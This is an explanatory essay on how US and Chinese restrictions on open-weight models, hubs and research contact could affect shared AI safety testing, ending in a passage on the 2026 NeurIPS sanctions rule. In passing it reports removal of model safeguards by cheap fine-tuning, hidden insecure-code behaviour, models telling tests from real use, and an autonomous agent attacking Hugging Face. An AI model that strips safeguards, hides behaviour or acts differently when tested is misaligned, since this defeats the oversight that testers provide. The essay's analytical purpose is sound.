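# Would splitting open-model ecosystems along national lines weaken shared safety norms and evaluations?

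## Open-weight models, model hubs and what countries share

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers. Developers in China, the United States, France, South Korea and other countries publish such models, mostly through a few websites called model hubs. People elsewhere then test the models, alter them and build products on them, often without speaking to the developer. Governments in the United States and China have begun to restrict this exchange or to consider restricting it. If the restrictions tightened until each country had its own ecosystem, developers and testers might lose some of the benchmarks, independent tests, documentation and habits of caution they now share. How much they would lose depends on how much they share today and on which kinds of contact governments cut off.

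### What a developer publishes

A language model turns text into numbers, runs them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them over trillions of fragments until the model predicts well. The developer ends up with files that contain the weights and a short description of the layers, so that other people's software can run the model. Model sizes vary widely. In 2026 the largest open-weight release from a Chinese laboratory in a given month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises a mid-year report by Hugging Face, the main international hub. Models with fewer than 1 billion weights account for 83% of all downloads in that hub's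 history.

A hosted model, by contrast, stays on its owner's servers. Users send requests over the internet, and the owner can log them, refuse some, change the model overnight or switch it off for whole countries. In the summer of 2026, a brief ban cut off overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5 (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Nobody can cut off access in this way to an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded. Control over refusals also passes from the owner to whoever runs the model. When an autonomous AI agent attacked Hugging Face, the hub's staff tried to analyse the captured attack code with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines.

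An open-weight release includes less than an open-source one, although many people use the terms interchangeably. In Chinese usage, "open source" AI mostly means open weights, as People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains. In ordinary software, open source means that anyone can read the code, rebuild the program, change it and pass it on. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code, so users cannot reproduce the model from scratch. A tester who has the weights can put any question to the model and inspect its internal calculations, but without the training data cannot look up whether it included the test questions.

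Publication is also permanent. A developer can delete the page on the hub but not the copies that others have made, and nobody has to install a corrected version. Licences help only a little. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military projects used its models anyway. The safeguards are weak too, because a developer teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its weights, and anyone who holds the weights can adjust them again. Users who train a model further for a harmless purpose sometimes weaken its refusals without noticing.

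### From upload to product

The Chinese technology company Alibaba publishes a family of open-weight models called Qwen, including Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion weights. To release a model like this, a developer uploads the weight files to a hub with a licence and a model card, which describes the model, its tests and its known risks. The hub puts all of this on a public page, where anyone can download the files.

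AI Singapore, the city-state's national AI programme, was one of those who did. It had switched from Meta's models to Qwen the year before, as TechNode reported in *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Its staff fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B (trained it further for a narrower purpose) in English and Southeast Asian languages. The resulting derivative has its own hub page. The card for AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* lists the base model, the seven regional languages, the public funder and the licence, which permits almost any reuse.

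A user called toeniant then quantized the derivative, rounding its weights so that they take up less memory. Going from two bytes per weight to half a byte shrinks a model with 27 billion weights from 54 gigabytes to 13.5, which a good home computer can hold. The hosting company FriendliAI lists this compressed copy, with a sample request in Malay for a four-room flat near Tampines under $500,000. The model card says the model "has not been aligned for safety" and leaves safety training to developers and users. For benchmark results, it refers them to a leaderboard and to the card of the uncompressed model, so the published scores are for a different file from the one a customer would run.

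Long chains like this are common. According to The AI Wire, Qwen's own team published 54 of the 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a file format for running models on modest hardware.

Once a derivative of an open-weight model goes into a commercial product, its origin may no longer be visible. In March 2026 Cursor, an American maker of AI coding software, launched a model called Composer 2 without saying that it was built from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). A Cursor vice-president said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing. At launch, buyers would not have known which base model's safety tests to look up.

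### The two main hubs, and whose models people use

Hugging Face (2026) reported in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* that it had 13 million users and more than 500,000 public datasets in 2025. By August 2026, it hosted 2.96 million public model repositories. Of these, 85.6% have had fewer than 200 downloads, while 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads.

Hugging Face's Chinese counterpart is ModelScope, which Alibaba and a committee of the China Computer Federation started in November 2022. ModelScope has over 170,000 models and nearly 30,000 datasets, according to its own report, *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). That is about a seventeenth as many models as Hugging Face has, but ModelScope claims far more users. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, spoke in November 2026 of 33 million developers in 239 countries and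 regions, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit highlights China's open-source AI push* (2026). The same article puts the number of users of China's "national-level" open-source AI communities at 11 million. I would not rely on either number for a comparison.

The two hubs overlap a good deal. China blocks Hugging Face, but Blankvoort (2025) found in *The Chinese-Western divide in AI* that most major Chinese releases also appear there.

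Chinese models lead on most measures of recent use. They made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year before its March 2026 report, the largest share of any country. In August Rai reported 3 billion downloads of Qwen models in six months, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's in 2026. The Qwen figure comes from Alibaba, which makes the models, and the other two come from Hugging Face, so the ratio means little. Counts of derivatives are a fairer comparison because they all come from Hugging Face. Its August report, which Constellation Research quotes, lists 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, and the ratio it gives for Meta implies about 58,000.

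Developers outside China do much of the work of building on Chinese models. Of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, 49.3% started from Chinese models and 35.9% from American ones (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*). In 2023 the Chinese share was 1.2%. Most American releases above 100 billion weights in 2026 are also built on a Chinese model.

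Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face date from 2022, and none date from 2026. Roughly half of all downloads over the past four years went to models by individuals or by groups with no clear national base. Anyone writing a rule that sorts models by country would have to decide how to classify these, as well as models like the compressed SEA-LION, which combines Chinese weights, Singaporean training and rounding by one user.

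### Tests, norms and acceptable risk

A safety norm is a practice that developers expect of one another, such as publishing a plan for managing severe risks. Twelve companies published or updated such plans in 2025, and most risk management remains voluntary (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Before some releases in 2025, developers tested whether a model could meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon, and added safeguards when they could not rule it out. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. In late 2025, an earlier SEA-LION model ranked first among open models under 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages. In red-teaming, which is less uniform, testers deliberately try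 to make a model misbehave, perhaps by presenting a forbidden request as fiction, so that someone can fix the weakness.

Two countries can share a test without agreeing on how much risk to accept. Suppose institutes in both countries give a model the same 200 questions about handling dangerous viruses, and both count 120 correct answers. If one government forbids release above 100 correct answers and the other above 160, only the second would allow the model's release, even though the institutes understand each other's results. The two governments might also agree that no model should help a novice start an epidemic, but test for this in such different ways that neither can use the other's findings.

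A split could therefore damage shared tests without affecting the limits, or the reverse. The limits are not shared now. Özcan and colleagues found no widely adopted standard for when to release the weights of advanced models, and noted that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

### Four degrees of separation

"Splitting" an ecosystem can mean several things, which affect testers differently. Suppose a developer in country A makes an open-weight model called Larch, and a safety tester works in country B.

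| Degree | What changes | What the tester can still do | What becomes harder or stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate hubs | Each country has its own main hub, but both carry Larch's weights | Download Larch, run any test, try to strip out its safeguards, write to the developer | Finding the model, confirming that the copy is genuine, noticing corrections to its card |
| Use restriction | B forbids some or all organisations to deploy or buy Larch | Run the same tests in a laboratory, if research downloads remain lawful | Studying Larch in real use in B, finding clients who will pay for tests |
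| Access restriction | A rule or block in either country keeps Larch from people in B | Test copies saved earlier, read results from elsewhere | Testing new versions |
| Exchange restriction | A rule limits contact between people in A and B | Test Larch alone and publish the results, if the weights remain available | Reporting flaws privately, joint research, agreeing on methods |

Any of these four can happen without the others. A government could allow every download but forbid its researchers to work with the developer, or ban Larch from public offices while its scientists write papers with the developer's. Real policies may combine two or three of them.

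Under separate hubs, the tester often relies on a mirror, a copy kept at another address. The tester can easily check that copy if the developer publishes a hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file and that changes if the file does. An access restriction is harder to work around, but it is incomplete for an open-weight model. Old copies stay where they are, and a developer in a third country may publish a derivative that B's tester can lawfully obtain. Tests on that derivative would give only indirect evidence about Larch, since the extra training may have changed the model's behaviour. If Larch were a hosted model, the tester would have no old copy to use and would have to stop work on the day the block began.

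An exchange restriction can do harm even if the files still circulate. A tester who finds a way around Larch's safeguards then has to either stay silent or publish the finding, which informs attackers at the same time as the developer.

### The sharing that exists today

No system exists in which every model gets the same careful tests and every laboratory reads the results, so none of these should be judged against one. Blankvoort, who tracks open models for the European Open Source AI Index, found in 2025 that lesser-known models on ModelScope and WiseModel, two Chinese hubs, often go unnoticed abroad, partly because few Western researchers read Chinese. Hugging Face finds that people mostly use models and datasets in the regions that produced them. Safety practice also differs within countries. When Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025, it published no assessment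 against its own safety framework. Bengio and colleagues report that the tests themselves have become less dependable because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

The effects of a split should be measured against this patchy arrangement. If nobody outside China examines a small model that appears only on ModelScope, restricting access to it would not reduce foreign testing. Restricting access to a Qwen release that foreign laboratories download, test and rebuild within days could prevent a lot of testing, which would also hurt the people running its thousands of derivatives.

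## How a national split is made and how far it has gone

A government that wants to separate its AI ecosystem from another country's can block websites, stop its agencies from buying foreign models, ban companies from using them, control exports or blacklist particular developers. Developers can also set regional limits. By December 2026, the United States and China had used most of these measures, mainly against narrow targets. Chinese limits on exporting the best models, and American limits on using Chinese models in private business, were still proposals.

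### Blocking a website

A network block requires internet providers to stop domestic users from reaching a foreign site. China has blocked Hugging Face since at least 12 September 2023, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Matsakis reported in *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China* (2023) that the company confirmed the problem that October, and that a spokesperson said it could do little about government regulations. The Chinese authorities gave no clear reason. Matsakis suggests that they may have acted under rules from August 2023, which require companies to register AI services and follow content restrictions.

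China has been more lenient with GitHub, the main site for sharing program code. It has blocked all or part of the site at times, but people can still reach it intermittently, probably because so many Chinese programmers need it for their jobs. In a thread that later disappeared from the question-and-answer site Zhihu, one user complained that blocking Hugging Face was "strangling our own competitiveness".

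The block keeps people in China off the Hugging Face site, but foreigners can still download Chinese models there. Someone who can reach both sites, such as an engineer in Singapore, can also copy a model from Hugging Face to a Chinese hub, where anyone in China can download it. The copy usually lacks the discussion threads and later corrections to the model card.

ModelScope, which was already ten months old at the time of the block, has filled much of the gap. It still holds fewer than half as many models as the 365,000 that Hugging Face hosted when it confirmed the block. China now has a working hub of its own, but its developers still need Hugging Face to reach foreign users.

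### Rules for government buyers

A procurement ban binds public agencies and the companies that sell to them. American states began by restricting DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes one state's executive order, which barred employees from using DeepSeek's AI on government devices, contractors from using it on state equipment, and everyone from using it over the state's wireless networks.

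The federal government has a general procedure for such bans. In 2018 Congress set up a council to identify risky suppliers. The council recommends exclusions, and then the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decides for civilian agencies, the Department of Defense for military ones, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies, as Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains.

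DHS used this power against DeepSeek on 24 July 2026 but did not disclose the order until October, as Nagle noted in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026). Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems at once. The order also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies had 60 days to request an exception. If that period began on 24 July, it ended about four weeks before the public learned of the order.

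Most of the risks that DHS lists come from DeepSeek's own app and servers. The app collects personal data and sends prompts to China, where the state has wide powers to demand access. Neither happens when an agency runs downloaded weights on its own computers. For that use, DHS warns only that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The order still appears to ban both the app and the downloaded weights. It does not cover other Chinese models such as Qwen and Kimi.

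The order may also hinder testing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests Chinese models, is a civilian agency within the Commerce Department. Bot Mutiny mentions no exemption for research, so NIST's staff would probably need an exception to study a DeepSeek model on the agency's ordinary systems.

The ban can fail when an agency does not know which model a product uses. For example, an agency might license an office assistant whose maker fine-tuned DeepSeek's weights and renamed the result, as Cursor did with Kimi. DHS encourages agencies to monitor their network traffic for anything unusual, but a model running on local machines sends no traffic to DeepSeek.

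The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has drafted a broader contract clause for AI. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected that even the revised version could exclude open-source AI (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). Such a clause could shut American open-weight models out of federal work along with Chinese ones.

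### Bans on commercial use

The United States does not generally ban private companies from using Chinese models commercially. In the summer of 2026, some American AI experts wanted the government to regulate the use of these models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Congress took a gentler approach in September by advancing a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)).

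On 20 November the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, the result of a seven-month investigation. They had asked three American companies, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the maker of Cursor), how they used Chinese models.

The House findings show how much a commercial ban on Chinese models would have to cover. Airbnb's assistant, built on Qwen, handles roughly 80,000 customer exchanges a day, and another customised Qwen model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on computing for each, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or kept a contract with one, so an inspector could not find the models by looking through invoices.

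The report makes 12 recommendations. The chairmen would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an American open-weight programme and systematic tests of Chinese models. None of the recommendations listed by Bot Mutiny, or by Smalley in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), would stop Airbnb from using Qwen for customer service.

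Some of the proposals could make safety testing easier. The chairmen recommend both a standard for recording where a model came from and an AI "bill of materials" that lists the models and other components in a product. With such a list, Cursor's customers would have known about Kimi from the start.

### Export controls

An export control binds whoever would send the controlled item abroad, which for a hosted model is the company running it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide,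 including for American testers.

By early July the government had lifted the controls on Fable, after Anthropic added safeguards. The Straits Times reported that Mythos, which Anthropic designed for cybersecurity professionals, was still available only to some "trusted" American organisations. Users can also get around limits on hosted models by disguising who they are. The House Homeland Security Committee cites federal findings that Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models.

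An export control on open weights works only before they are first uploaded. If a government allowed downloads at home but forbade them abroad, the hub would have to check every user's identity, and any user could still pass the files on. A serious export control therefore comes close to a ban on publishing the weights.

In June and early July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, both closed and open, three people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of proprietary AI technology as national security offences. Two of the sources said the limits might apply only to future models. It was unclear whether or when the limits would take effect.

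The Straits Times also describes a scheme that Chinese legal experts proposed in May. Developers would register basic open-source tools with a simple filing, and more advanced technology would go through a security review. The government would keep the most sensitive models from public release or restrict them to domestic use. Foreign testers could then keep working on small Chinese models but could lose access to new versions of the models with the most dangerous capabilities.

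Nine days after the Reuters report, China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must" encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". In the same speech he called for "security and controllability" and for better safeguards against loss of control. The phrase about openness goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them, and disagrees with observers who concluded that it had chosen openness.

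Webster's reading fits the July talks, since a government can welcome today's releases and still prepare limits for stronger ones. Beijing could have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently found their risks acceptable. The releases also bring China goodwill, and possibly customers for its cloud services. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change officials' minds. The state already watches the platforms where dissidents would have to organise, and the largest models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible trigger for limits.

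The Straits Times reports that China has also extended travel curbs to leading AI staff at private companies. These staff may then miss the conferences and workshops where they would meet foreign testers, even while their company's model weights remain free to download.

### Company blacklists

The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which nobody may export controlled American goods or technology without a licence. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, makes the GLM models and is on the list. The listing restricts what suppliers can export to Zhipu, but it does not stop Americans from downloading the models that Zhipu gives away, such as GLM-5.2.

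The listing hinders information going to Zhipu more than information coming from it. An American laboratory that wants to help Zhipu's engineers fix a weakness has to consider whether its advice counts as an export of technology. Some laboratories will probably decide that helping a foreign company is not worth the legal fees.

A House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), would have the government identify and sanction companies that copy American models through improper mass querying, according to PixelMind AI. Its effect on testers would depend on the sanctions. Testers could still write to a company's engineers if the government only banned selling it chips, but they might not be able to if it banned all dealings with the company.

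### Developers' own limits

A developer can write a regional limit into its licence. Meta's licence for Llama 4, an open-weight family from 2025, grants no rights in the models to individuals or companies based in the European Union. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. These terms only stop people who respect them, so they tend to exclude the testers whose results others would trust most. For example, a careful university in Paris has no permission from Meta to run Llama 4, though a less careful hobbyist there could still run a copy from a third party.

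### What is law in December 2026

| Measure | Status | Degree of separation |
|---|---|---|
| China's block on Hugging Face | In force since at least September 2023 | Separate hubs for models that appear on both sides; access restriction for the rest |
| China's travel curbs on AI staff | In force | Exchange restriction |
| Chinese limits on overseas access to top models | Under discussion | Access restriction |
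| US state orders against DeepSeek | Issued from early 2025 | Use restriction |
| US law on DeepSeek in intelligence agencies' national security systems | Passed in December 2025 | Use restriction |
| DHS order on DeepSeek | In force since July 2026 | Use restriction |
| Zhipu's place on the Entity List | In force | Partial exchange restriction |
| US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Imposed in June 2026; lifted for Fable; Mythos still restricted in July | Access restriction |
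| Federal contract clause on AI | Draft, with industry comments in August 2026 | Use restriction |
| September bill on American open-source models | Proposed | None directly |
| House chairmen's bans for federal work and critical infrastructure | Recommended in November 2026 | Use restriction |
| H.R. 8283, on copying American models | Proposed | Possible exchange restriction |
| Regional terms in developers' licences | In force for some models | Use or access restriction, by contract |

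No measure in the table stops a private American laboratory from downloading a Chinese open-weight model and testing it. Most of the American rules in force concern what governments run on their own systems, and almost all of those name a single company. The June controls did cut testers off, but they applied to two American hosted models. Of the proposals, China's would damage foreign testing most, because only it could stop new weights from being published at all.

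### The security case and the replies

The House chairmen worry most about dependence. They compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a House committee warned against it in 2012, because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove, because people rename them and build them into other products. CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, argues that widespread use of Chinese AI gives Beijing leverage even when no one there acts.

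The committees' own evidence for this is weaker than the comparison suggests. DoorDash told them that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. A company that has downloaded Qwen can keep running it for as long as it likes, whatever the Chinese government decides. If China stopped publishing models, American users would fall behind gradually as better ones appeared elsewhere. They do depend on China for the next version. In the ranking the committees used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

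Hidden behaviour is a better reason to keep the models out of sensitive systems. The House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Ordinary tests can miss such a flaw because few testers would think to mention those topics in a coding prompt. This is a reason to be cautious about using the models, but also to keep the weights available to as many testers as possible.

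The chairmen also object to Chinese developers' use of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens" from American models, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The White House had made a similar accusation in April, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026). A ban on using the resulting models would make distillation less rewarding but would not stop Chinese companies from querying American models. American companies also openly sell training data to Chinese laboratories, worth about $500 million a year according to a Forbes article cited in the House report.

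After DHS published its order, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". But two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities privately had a similar fear, that Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might turn it against China.

The strongest evidence for restriction concerns cyberattacks. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits without human help about as well as Mythos Preview, which its maker had held back from general release five months earlier. The House report estimates that removing most of the Zhipu model's safeguards costs $4,400 and lowers its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. The chairmen also point to South Korea, where an attacker broke into several large banks and other financial institutions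 in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

Restrictions on use do little about this danger, because criminals do not follow procurement rules. Withholding the weights of the most capable models would do more, and China's government is the one discussing this. Foreign defenders and testers would lose those models too.

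## What sanctions did to shared code and research venues

Programmers and researchers have for years faced restrictions comparable to those governments now place on AI models. Because of American sanctions, a code-hosting site cut off users in several regions, an open-source project dropped some of its Russian maintainers, and the organisers of two research venues excluded people from Chinese companies. Public code and papers mostly remained available across borders. The sanctions more easily disrupted contact between the people who wrote, repaired and reviewed them, and withdrawing a rule did not always restore that contact.

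### How sanctions apply to a website or a conference

US sanctions apply to Americans, who run many of the sites and conferences where programmers and computer scientists share their work. GitHub is based in San Francisco, and the foundation behind NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, is based in San Diego. Both have to follow US law even when the author, the reviewer and the reader all live abroad.

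Their duties depend on which rule applies. An embargo on a place, such as Crimea, bars most services to anyone living there. The Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) bars Americans from almost all dealings with the people and companies on it, and with any company that is at least half owned by them. The Entity List, where the Commerce Department put Zhipu, restricts exports of goods and technology. Another Treasury list only stops Americans from investing in certain Chinese companies. Export controls mostly don't cover public code and research, but they can cover private files and unpublished manuscripts.

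A careful lawyer could work through these differences for each user or author. Often nobody does, because the Treasury can fine an organisation for breaking the rules unintentionally, while an organisation that wrongly turns someone away rarely faces consequences. If a conference received 20,000 papers with five authors each, it would have to check 100,000 affiliations against the right list, including who owns each company. It would be far less work to link to a government search tool and tell anyone who appears in it not to submit.

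Individuals make the same calculation. "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side," a computer science professor at an American public university told The Wire China for *The AI Science Separation* (2026). The professor's research is public, but they are still very careful about contact with colleagues in China for fear of attracting scrutiny.

### GitHub's users in Iran, Syria and Crimea

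On 28 July 2019, GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, confirmed that the site had blocked users in Iran, Syria, Crimea and other regions to comply with American trade law, according to Silicon Republic's *GitHub has blocked developers from Iran, Syria and Crimea* (2019). Friedman said it was "painful" to hear how the restrictions had hurt people, and that the company had tried to do no more than the law required. Public project folders, called repositories, remained open to everyone.

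The rules GitHub still applies in Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk show what users in other sanctioned places lost. A programmer in these three regions can write and share public code, but only for personal communication, not for business. They cannot use a private repository, or download or delete the files already in it. Someone with a free individual account can regain access to the files by making the repository public, but cannot reverse that choice. That is a poor option if the repository holds a customer's data or an unfinished security fix.

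GitHub restricts organisations in Crimea more if they have paid accounts. It turns their public repositories into read-only archives, while organisations with free accounts keep full use of theirs. People everywhere can still copy the archived code, but the organisation that wrote it can no longer correct it there.

GitHub uses internet addresses, payment records and similar evidence to decide whom to restrict, not nationality or ethnicity. Iranians living in Berlin are therefore not restricted for being Iranian, but a Berlin resident who visits Crimea can be, and the account may stay restricted until the trip is over. GitHub also restricts organisations whose key members have strong enough ties to a sanctioned place. Anyone wrongly flagged has to appeal and send proof.

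Iranian programmers got their access back about 17 months after Friedman's statement. On 5 January 2021, GitHub's *Advancing developer freedom* announced a US government licence covering public and private services, both free and paid. According to MSPoweruser, Friedman said the company had spent two years persuading the Treasury's sanctions office that developers' use of GitHub served American policy on free speech. An Iranian university could now open an account and work with its students on private code. The licence does not cover people on the SDN list or certain government officials, and payment companies may still refuse Iranian cards.

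The licence was a good result, but it took a company owned by Microsoft two years of lobbying to get it. A small model hub or a volunteer benchmark project would have trouble doing the same. Users who could not wait had to host their private work elsewhere, and a licence does not make them return.

### China's substitute, and who controls it

GitHub has never cut off China as it did Iran, but the Chinese government has prepared for the possibility. The Berlin think tank MERICS explains in *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* that Chinese technologists and officials have long worried that Washington might extend export controls to open-source software. The government therefore increased its support for Gitee, a Chinese code host, and for Chinese alternatives, such as Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore, to the American software that most developers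 use to build models. MERICS considered it unlikely that Washington would extend the controls in this way.

In May 2022 Gitee closed many public repositories to outside readers until its staff had reviewed them, and required a review before any new repository could become public. It said it had no choice but gave little explanation, and many Chinese programmers suspected that the authorities had ordered the review to censor content. A programmer who had moved to Gitee to avoid American sanctions could now have a project hidden from colleagues abroad for a reason unrelated to those sanctions.

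ModelScope operates under the same government and could face a similar order. Foreign testers could then suddenly be unable to see models hosted only on ModelScope, even without an American or Chinese export rule, but they would still see models that are also on Hugging Face.

Separate software frameworks cause a less visible problem by making open models harder for foreigners to test. The state-backed Peng Cheng Lab built its open language model, PengCheng Mind, on the MindSpore framework. A foreign tester whose software is built for PyTorch, the usual American framework, must first convert such a model and then check that the conversion has not changed its behaviour. Because of this extra work, fewer people will test the weights even though they are available.

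### The Linux kernel's Russian maintainers

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Thousands of programmers contribute to it, and a file called MAINTAINERS lists who looks after each part. A programmer who changes a network driver sends the change to the people listed for that driver, who review it and pass it to higher-level maintainers.

On 18 October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior developers, removed about a dozen people from the file, most of them with Russian email addresses. In the accompanying note, he cited "various compliance requirements" and said the people could come back if they provided sufficient documentation, but he did not name a law or describe the documents. When others protested, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, refused to reverse the change and blamed Russian trolls for much of the outcry.

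Several days later James Bottomley, another senior developer, gave a clearer explanation: anyone whose employer was on the SDN list, or was owned by a company on it, could not be a listed maintainer. He apologised for how the project had handled the matter and hoped the removals would satisfy the Treasury, so that nobody would have to take out code the Russians had already written.

That code stayed in the kernel, and Russians can still download and use Linux, but the project lost the people who maintained the code. Serge Semin, who had looked after several drivers, wrote a long farewell to the mailing list. Other maintainers can take over such work, but they may not own the hardware or know why the code was written the way it was.

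It is hard to judge how much maintenance the kernel lost from the number of maintainers who left, because even a dozen departures among thousands of people can leave a driver without its only expert. A fair estimate would compare how long changes waited for review before and after October 2024, both in the parts that lost a maintainer and in similar parts that did not.

The Linux kernel's leaders removed people before explaining why, and that order probably did as much harm as the rule itself. For several days, any contributor with a Russian address had reason to wonder who would be next. GitHub, by contrast, told users which services they had lost and how to appeal. Russia's digital ministry called the kernel removals discrimination and proposed a separate Linux community with other countries.

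The episode also shows a limit of a popular remedy for fragmentation, which is to have "vendor-neutral" foundations host shared AI tools and standards. Open-source developers and researchers recommended this at a 2025 forum in Paris, according to *Charting Strategic Directions for Global Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Osborne, 2025). Such a foundation keeps one company from controlling a project that its rivals also use, but it must still obey the law of the country where it is registered. The Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel and published Osborne's report, is American.

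### Huawei's reviewers in 2019

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is an American professional body that publishes a large share of the world's engineering research. In May 2019 the Commerce Department added Huawei to the Entity List. Later that month IEEE told its journal editors that Huawei employees could no longer review or edit papers. Huawei's engineers could still submit papers and attend conferences.

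IEEE's lawyers feared that sending a manuscript to a Huawei engineer for review might count as exporting technology, because manuscripts, unlike published papers, are not yet open to everyone. Chinese academics objected at once. Zhang Haixia, a professor at Peking University, resigned from IEEE editorial boards, and the China Computer Federation (CCF), the main society for Chinese computer scientists, suspended its cooperation with IEEE's communications society.

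IEEE lifted the restriction in early June, within days of its becoming public, after the Commerce Department clarified that the rules allowed Huawei staff to review. The Entity List itself had not changed. The lawyers had read it too broadly. (Huawei's listing also disrupted technical standards work, which took longer to repair.)

### NeurIPS in 2026

Seven years later NeurIPS, a larger venue, made a similar mistake. By then Chinese researchers had become some of its most important contributors. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) analysed every paper NeurIPS accepted in 2025 and concluded that three hubs, Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco, increasingly shape leading AI research. The Wire China reports that, by the same group's count, China was ahead of the United States in papers presented and Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the top contributor.

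On 23 March 2026 the organisers published a handbook for that year's conference. It linked to a broad US government database of sanctioned entities and indicated that those entities and their collaborators could not take part. The companies affected included Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* named the chipmaker SMIC as another. All five were on the Treasury's investment list, which stops Americans from buying their shares but does not cover reviewing their papers.

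Readers disagreed about what the organisers had banned. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) described the rule as covering the SDN list, which is narrower than the database. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reported that others were unsure whether it applied to publishing, editing, reviewing or all three. Some senior researchers resigned their roles before the rule's scope was clear to them.

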